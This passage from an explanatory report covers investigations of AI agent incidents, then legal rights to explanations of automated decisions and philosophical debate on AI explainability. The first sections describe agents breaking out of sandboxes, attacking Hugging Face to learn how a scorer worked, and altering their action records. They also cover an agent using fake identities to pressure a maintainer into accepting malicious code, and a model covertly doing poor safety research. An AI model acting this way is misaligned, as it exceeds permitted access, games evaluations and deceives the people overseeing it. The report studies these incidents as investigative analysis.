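Newer models do better, though Anthropic isn't sure why. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement in reasoning to the models' wider practice in accepting failure. In a related test, models could finish a task only by breaking out of a restricted environment. Anthropic suspects that newer models did better on this test mainly because flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating were removed.

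Some experimental evidence supports the second idea. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked a simulated copy of the platform Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did. This shows that cheating in training can lead to such attacks, but not that it led to the PyPI incident.

A more basic weakness of the simulated exercises is that they can't show what the newer models would do if they mistook real surroundings for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did. In the exercises, the newer models behaved harmfully only after correctly writing that their surroundings were fake.

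In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done poor work on safety research, but the company could not find the exact cause.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets.

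OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over three visits they spent six days at OpenAI, where they worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
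- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they collaborate?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. A language model read the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive it found. It tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It also tagged 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

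It is hard to tell from the 97 and the 89 which motive mattered more. METR bases its conclusion on a second classification, in which the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30%. METR says the line between the two motives is often ambiguous, and it didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

The agents' prior knowledge is better evidence. Days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers themselves, so stolen answers would have been of little use. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. They acted on a false belief, and an investigator has to know about that belief to understand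 what they did.

The agents were also less mistaken about the attack than Mythos 5 was. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the hack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

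METR concluded that the benchmark, ExploitGym, had contributed to what happened. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found the messages.

### The limits of METR's inquiry

METR couldn't test the motive it had inferred. The obvious test was to rerun an agent without its mistaken belief about the scorer and see whether it still joined the attack, but about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that METR couldn't query. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

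The explanation therefore rests largely on traces. As with the pumping-station agent, traces are probably a better guide to long plans than to the choice to join in, which an agent could make in a single step. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. A habit of going along with other agents could have strongly influenced the choice to join in without appearing in the trace as a motive.

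In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record of their actions. METR found that they did this to fool the scorer, not people, and that every case it detected was a small and obvious test. It could not rule out subtler alterations.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days. METR handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also run about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

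METR was more concerned about bias, because the analysing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change in innocent-sounding terms, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. Anthropic's monitor had made a similar error when it accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed a lie.

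METR's account is strongest on what happened, because METR could trace messages to the agents that sent and read them. The account is weaker on why individual agents joined. It doesn't address why OpenAI's training produced models that would behave like this, because that was outside the agreed scope.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Anthropic's configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation for this kind of behaviour, because AISI's agents behaved similarly with internet access that AISI had given them on purpose, so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in late July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure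 a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). One unusual run could account for much of the gap between the models, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort.

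AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete their task, and lists several factors that contributed:

- The agents were persistent.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the rules.
- The agents had open internet access, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outside systems.

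AISI checked its own records and found that the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. The other factors are plausible, but AISI's summary includes no reruns that would separate their effects. Anthropic's research model, which gave up as soon as it was allowed to, is better evidence that impossible tasks can lead to attacks, though it was a different model in a different exercise.

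AISI made more cautious claims about what the agents believed than Anthropic had in July. It could not say when they understood that they were acting in the real world, and called the evidence so far mixed. The technical report repeats this uncertainty in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The agent's attempts to hide its intentions from the maintainer don't settle the question, because it could have done the same if it thought the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic plans to analyse these transcripts too, and the edits it used on the PyPI transcript would be a natural place to start.

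### Independent investigation

Two days before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, METR published a proposal for how independent investigators could study agents' behaviour after an incident. The inquiry at OpenAI answered many of the proposal's questions, but METR lists three that the inquiry did not cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic attempted to answer the third question in its own root-cause analysis.

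The inquiry's findings also depended on the investigators' access. By the end of their first visit, they had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which later turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. They took 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had sent them. They learned only on this visit that agents had successfully altered some of the records. A report based on the first visit would have missed this, and its readers could not have detected the omission.

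METR's independence had limits. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR also acknowledges worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators, who work under Annex 13, don't depend on airlines to invite them back.

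Anthropic has agreed to let METR conduct a longer investigation of all four of its incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR is allowed to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic was also discussing letting METR run the models involved. That would allow METR to repeat the reruns and try its own edits, which it couldn't do with OpenAI's main model. Anthropic has also published the PyPI transcript so that other researchers can check Anthropic's interpretation.

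METR's review was still to come when Anthropic published its reassessment in September. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but was still working out the scope when it published its report. If both reviews go ahead, METR will have been the outside investigator in all three cases, each time on terms it had to negotiate with the organisation it was investigating.

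## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

METR could investigate only with the companies' agreement, but the law sometimes entitles a person or a regulator to an account of an automated decision. The main rules put the duty to provide it on a company or a public body, not on the AI system.

| Rule | Who owes the account | Who receives it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Whoever controls the personal data | The person the decision is about | The procedure and principles actually applied |
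| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that used the system | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The company that supplied the system | A national regulator | A report of a serious incident linked to the system |
| US credit law | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal |

An organisation can often meet a legal duty to explain an automated decision by describing its procedure and the main factors, without giving a faithful account of what caused the decision.

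### The phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

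Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. In an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court had held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. The agency could therefore owe CK an explanation even though it was the operator that refused the contract.

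Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, though the operator had been told the opposite. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her more information. The company sent nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

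CK went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

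The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation, but not necessarily to everything on this list. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

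The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to some degree. The Court held that if the real check had produced a different result from the one CK was shown, the agency had to explain the difference. But an explanation can meet this standard and still leave out a lot. If the agency truthfully told her that it had used her age, sex and address, and that she would have passed with a different address, she would have grounds to object to the use of her address, but she wouldn't know why that address counted against her in the model.

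CK also couldn't be sure that the explanation was true. The Austrian court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check this, but the Court of Justice did not include that requirement in its answer. CK had noticed a problem only because the agency's account contradicted the refusal, and she probably would not have challenged a more plausible account.

A regulator or court is better able to check. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also cover how the company used the data, not just which data it used.

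EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Neither version is likely to help the driver who ran into the van, because the van braked in response to what its cameras detected on the road and did not assess her or her personal data.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, including those a person makes with an AI system's help. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system, must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements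 of the decision.

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a model's risk score and the applicant's payslips. The bank might write that the model rated the applicant 7 out of 10 for risk, that the employee weighed this against the payslips, and that the short time in the current job was decisive. This describes the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and a court could find it sufficient even though it doesn't explain why the model gave a 7.

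In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that courts and regulators should read Article 86 in light of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, and that an explanation should let people recognise possible breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. These are proposals for official guidelines, and Article 86 doesn't expressly require any of them. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

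Article 86 also leaves out many of the systems that matter most for safety. According to the law firm Steptoe, it excludes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The agent that silenced the pumping station's alarm would probably be one of these. If so, the customers whose street flooded would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although a customer who was refused credit by the same company might have one.

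### Reporting serious incidents

The pumping station would still come under *Article 73*, also published by the European Commission, which covers serious incidents involving any high-risk system. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report to the national regulator as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted date depends on the incident:

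- 2 days after learning of a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days after learning of a death
- 15 days after learning of any other serious incident.

A link between the system and the harm triggers the report. The water company's supplier could establish that link from the log, which shows that the agent silenced the alarm and that the main then burst. The supplier wouldn't need to know whether the maintenance note or the manager's instruction had influenced the agent, and nobody could find that out reliably in two days. Article 73 allows for this by letting the provider submit an incomplete report first.

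The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable for learned systems, since retraining the agent could make it impossible to rerun the original decision. But the rule only requires notice, and a regulator that doesn't understand why the old parameters matter may not ask for a copy.

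The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by August 2025. It published a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

It is hard to tell whether Articles 73 and 86 apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Articles 73 and 86, so that part keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, the date also given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

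But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules start to apply. However, Digital Policy Alert lists incident reporting as already applicable to AI in certain regulated products. The earlier date fits the timetable's wording better, but it would give companies a duty whose scope depends on rules that aren't yet in effect.

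According to the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally does not cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

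### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary to Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

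The commentary also suggests how to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the applicant has 60 points and needs 85:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
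|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Debts | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 25 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 20 points for credit history when compared with people who only just passed, but 20 points for income when compared with all applicants. The lender may lawfully use either comparison, so it could give either factor as the main reason for the same refusal. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because its explanations depend on the choice of baseline. With only three factors, the lender could list them all, but with 50, the choice of comparison could determine which ones the applicant hears about.

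A neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one may use a method such as SHAP to estimate each factor's effect. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for some models. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't choose the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason.

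These circulars were guidance, and the CFPB can withdraw guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. The duty to state specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

The US rule is stricter than Article 86 in one respect, because the reasons must be the ones that counted in the model's own scoring. But the applicant receives only a short list of reasons and has no easy way to check it. A notice that reads "insufficient length of credit history" is equally convincing whether or not the lender tested its explanation method.

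### What a court needs after an accident

None of these rules gives the injured driver an explanation of why the van braked, so she may have to sue. In a negligence claim, she would generally have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her injury by that failure. In a product liability claim, she would have to prove that the van was defective and the defect caused her injury, but usually not that anyone was careless.

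In *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell argue that technical explanations should be matched to the facts a claimant has to prove. Some explanations are therefore much more useful than others.

Fault depends on what people did, so the best evidence is likely to be in the company's documents, such as a test report on braking for shadows or the manager's decision to leave out the radar. A heatmap could matter if engineers made it before the crash. If it highlighted shadows and nobody followed up, the driver could argue that the company had been warned.

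To prove a defect, she could have an expert run the van's software on a thousand recordings of shadows on empty roads. If the software braked hard in 40 of them and a competing system did so in one, a court could find the van unreasonably dangerous without learning what happened inside the network.

Proving causation also requires rerunning the event, though the court may need a different rerun from the engineer's. An engineer edits out the shadow to find out what the network responded to. The court wants to know what would have happened if the company had done what it should have, so an expert would add the missing radar and leave the shadow in. Volvo ran simulations of this second kind after the Tempe crash. Its own braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20, which would easily meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" if the court accepted the simulations' assumptions.

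The water company's customers can use the same approach. They couldn't show through reruns that the maintenance note probably caused the flood, but they could instead blame the company for letting an agent silence pressure alarms without anyone checking. If an engineer on duty would have looked at the gauge and shut down the pump, the company's failure to have someone check caused the flood, whatever led the agent to silence the alarm.

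Attribution scores are much weaker evidence. The company's expert could choose a different baseline and produce a heatmap that highlights the man on the verge. US federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the testimony to be admitted, and they may consider whether the method has been tested and how often it is wrong. An expert who used the heatmap to choose which reruns to do, and then presented the reruns, would have stronger evidence.

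A reasoning trace can help prove what information an agent received. It is riskier as evidence of why the agent acted, partly because it is easy to read. A jury shown only Claude Mythos 5's trace might well have accepted that the model made an honest mistake about being in a simulation, as Anthropic did at first.

Courts already decide such cases without a full explanation of the software. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system was reaching for a dropped phone. The claimants argued, among other things, that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. The jury could accept that argument without knowing why the software hadn't stopped the car.

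The larger obstacle for most claimants is that the defendant has the logs, the model and the engineers. New EU product liability rules, which expressly cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, are meant to reduce this disadvantage. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions, so it may need a good explanation more than the claimant does.

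### The Trivago case

In an Australian case, experts successfully explained an algorithm to a court. Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rate for a room. For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer most prominently. Australia's consumer regulator sued, claiming that this offer was often not the cheapest and that the advertising was misleading.

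Computer scientists gave evidence on how Trivago's algorithm chose the top offer. In January 2020, the Federal Court found that the algorithm gave significant weight to the fee each booking site paid Trivago when a user clicked on its offer. Trivago's own data showed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. Trivago lost its appeal, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

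The claim was about how the site worked in general, so evidence of the algorithm's main factors and of its results across many listings was enough. The court didn't need to know why the algorithm had picked a particular offer for a particular hotel. Accident claims that rest on a pattern, such as a van often braking for shadows, can use the same kind of evidence. It would help much less with a claim that depended on what caused a single decision.

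## Whether AI should have to give reasons

A borrower who is refused a loan is legally entitled to more of an explanation than the driver who ran into the van. Philosophers disagree about whether either should have a right to an explanation, and some argue that it matters only whether the system makes good decisions.

### Reliability instead of reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement for medical AI to be explainable. The argument goes roughly like this:

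1. Doctors should use whatever does patients the most good.
2. Medicine understands the body so incompletely that tests of whether something works are often better evidence than theories of how it works.
3. Some opaque systems make more accurate diagnoses than the explainable alternatives.
4. Doctors should therefore use an opaque system if careful tests have shown that it is the most accurate.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But they have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible from cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

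London would still limit each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* defends a similar view called computational reliabilism, which holds that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how the algorithm works. Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) notes that reliability on this view requires more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photos of their faces wouldn't count as reliable even with a high score, because experts know that faces aren't a reliable sign of criminality.

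The comparison with drugs works less well for rare accidents. Suppose a van has a chance *p* of killing someone in any given mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this falls below 5% only when

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The company would need 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the van kills less than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads. A software update can also change the van's network overnight, whereas aspirin stays the same from one year to the next. After an update, the company has to argue that the old miles are still evidence that the van is safe, which is easier if it has some idea of how the network makes decisions. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sees this difficulty as one of the two main problems with opacity in medicine, where it can be hard to tell whether a model will work outside the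 conditions it was tested in.

A well-known medical case gives both sides some support. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London argues that hospitals should use such a network only for what it learned to do, which is to predict deaths under normal care. But the researchers noticed the danger because they had also trained a model made of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Testing the network on more hospital records would only have confirmed its prediction.

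Reliability also doesn't settle questions about a single decision. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asks why, saying that the best surgeon in the world decided to do it doesn't answer the question. Similarly, a good safety record might justify putting the van on the road, but the injured driver can't learn from it whether the van was right to brake when it did.

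### Which decisions need a reason

Robbins also rejects a general duty to make AI explainable, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what made it. Robbins would ask a daughter who hit her brother to explain herself, but not one who suddenly started dancing. It would be odd to conclude from this that all children must be explainable, and Robbins thinks the same is true of AI.

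One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins considers it harmless because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the operator is no worse off than without it. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because operators might stop listening for the signs themselves, a concern Robbins acknowledges.

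Robbins would not allow machine learning for decisions that do need an explanation. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. But people who know that can write those considerations into ordinary software, so they don't need machine learning.

By Robbins's argument, the van's maker shouldn't use a neural network to decide when to brake, because hard braking can injure people. But knowing that a pedestrian is a good reason to brake and a shadow is a bad one isn't enough to write a program that recognises pedestrians. People can often spot a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. The argument is more convincing for loans, where simple models of the kind Rudin recommends may work about as well as a neural network.

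Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning, and that people want it only as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If something else serves those ends, nobody needs to interpret the model. A lender, for example, can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes for different groups. Krishnan also doubts that explaining what caused a decision would justify it. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked about their opinion, describes how their neurons are firing.

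When the aim is to prevent accidents, Krishnan's argument works only in some cases. Tesla's updates largely ended the unexplained braking, so drivers got most of what they needed without an explanation. But Anthropic had to find out whether Claude Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about being in a simulation or had been reckless. Correcting the test set-up might have been enough for an honest mistake, but recklessness also called for changes to the model's training. The explanation was still only a means to an end, as Krishnan could reply, but Anthropic could not have found out which problem it had without it.

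### Contesting decisions and limiting power

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations, which protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This is a set of abilities: to represent your interests to the people who make decisions, to plan your life around their rules, and to hold them to account for mistakes. The argument has four premises:

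1. People have a right to something if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't cost too much.
2. Informed self-advocacy is an interest of this kind wherever people are subject to powerful institutions that they can't avoid.
3. Opaque decisions threaten it, whether they come from an algorithm or a human bureaucracy.
4. Explanations protect it better than anything else would, at a tolerable cost.

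The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. The city could have sent an experienced teacher to watch the lessons of anyone who appealed, and corrected some of the model's mistakes without explaining any scores. But that wouldn't have helped teachers who wanted to know how to do better next year. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. According to MINT Research, a philosophy group they are both affiliated with, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

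Vredenburgh's argument supports only a limited right to explanation. Experts would explain, free of charge, an institution's rules and how different factors affect outcomes across the population. This would help the injured driver less than it would help the teachers. The driver could have kept farther back if she had known that the vans sometimes brake for shadows, but the company could tell everyone that by publishing it once, without explaining her crash.

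Seth Lazar, who leads MINT Research, argues from power rather than personal plans. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises his argument that people must be able to find out how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems could make this impossible. Good results wouldn't solve the problem, because people still can't challenge a benevolent ruler who keeps the rules secret.

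The regulator decided that driverless vans could use public roads, the company decided how readily they should brake, and every other driver has to live with the results. A van doesn't govern anyone by braking, so Lazar's argument is a better reason to make the regulator and the company defend those decisions in public than to make the company account for each time a van brakes.

### When opaque advice makes decisions worse

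Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should often want explanations. An AI system that advises a person can be accurate without improving that person's decisions. In one study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort.

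People can also trust good advice too little. In another study, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answers of a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% without the system. Their reluctance to change their answers explains why the advice didn't help much, but not why they did slightly worse with it.

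Opacity also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, probably because the two look alike. The causes of most errors are less obvious. An engineer who doesn't know why a system failed may have little choice but to retrain it on more data and hope that fixes the problem.

This shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people feature attributions or counterfactual explanations has made little or no difference to how well they use AI advice. A few studies had better results with explanations designed to make the answer easier to check. In a study of reasoning puzzles, people who got only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than people who also got explanations, and they kept relying on it when it became less accurate.

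Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that a person can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. One system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can justify it from the test results. A health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims automatically. An employee assesses the rest without AI advice, so someone can always give the reasons for a refusal.

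The water company could have done something similar by letting its agent report alarms but not silence them. An engineer would then have made the decision at step 40 and could have explained it. But this doesn't work for the van, which has to brake before anyone could read a suggestion.

### The double standard dispute

People often misreport their own reasons. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that regulators risk demanding more transparency from AI than people could provide. When people justify what they did, they talk about what they believed and wanted, and nobody expects an account of what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that AI should only have to offer the same kind of explanation.

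Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that nobody can guarantee that a scientist who classifies data has considered only the relevant features, but other scientists can still have good grounds for trusting the result. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that many explanations of AI are understandable without being complete, or even faithful to the network's calculations, and argues that giving such explanations is broadly the right approach.

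Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should sometimes have to meet a higher standard than people do, including in automated transport.

After the Asiana crash, the pilot told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to maintain the aircraft's speed. If AI only has to give explanations of the same kind, the van's maker need only say that the van believed there was an obstacle ahead.

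Investigators would learn much less from the van's explanation than they did from the pilot's. They already know how pilots train and what mistakes people make under pressure, so a short account from a pilot fills in most of what they need. They can also ask whether another pilot would have done the same. They have no such background knowledge about a network that can mistake a shadow for a solid object. The number of copies also matters, because a driver who habitually brakes for shadows makes one car dangerous, while the van's software may be running in 10,000 vehicles. Engineers can also test the van's explanation by rerunning the decision, which nobody can do with a pilot.

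Asking for more detail from the van therefore doesn't have to be a double standard. In both cases, investigators want an explanation accurate enough to help prevent the next crash. The pilot's mistaken belief was enough because it pointed to a need for better training on autothrottle modes. "The van believed there was an obstacle" isn't enough, because it could be true of every false alarm the van has had. For the same reason, Zerilli's case for incomplete explanations is stronger than the case for unfaithful ones. The display that showed the cargo captain runway length and crosswind was easy to understand, but it would have led engineers to look in the wrong place.

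Demanding too much explanation would also do harm. If self-driving vans that nobody fully understands injured half as many people as human drivers do, keeping them off the road until someone could explain every decision would mean more injuries. It is more reasonable to demand a detailed explanation after a serious accident, when the main burden is the investigators' time.

### Who could give the reason

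Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call someone *answerable* for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it. Being answerable is milder than being blamed, because the person may have a good answer. Ryan and colleagues hold that an AI system can't be answerable, since it has no agency and can only be a cause. If they are right, any duty to give reasons for what AI does falls on people.

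In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody may be responsible for the harm a machine causes, which he called a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control what it did, and nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns its own behaviour.

The argument is more convincing about blame than about answerability. Uber's engineers couldn't have predicted each false alarm, but they expected false alarms in general and programmed a one-second delay because of them. It makes sense to ask them to justify that delay, even if they turn out to have a good reason for it. Kiener's account of who must answer for a harm leads to the same conclusion.

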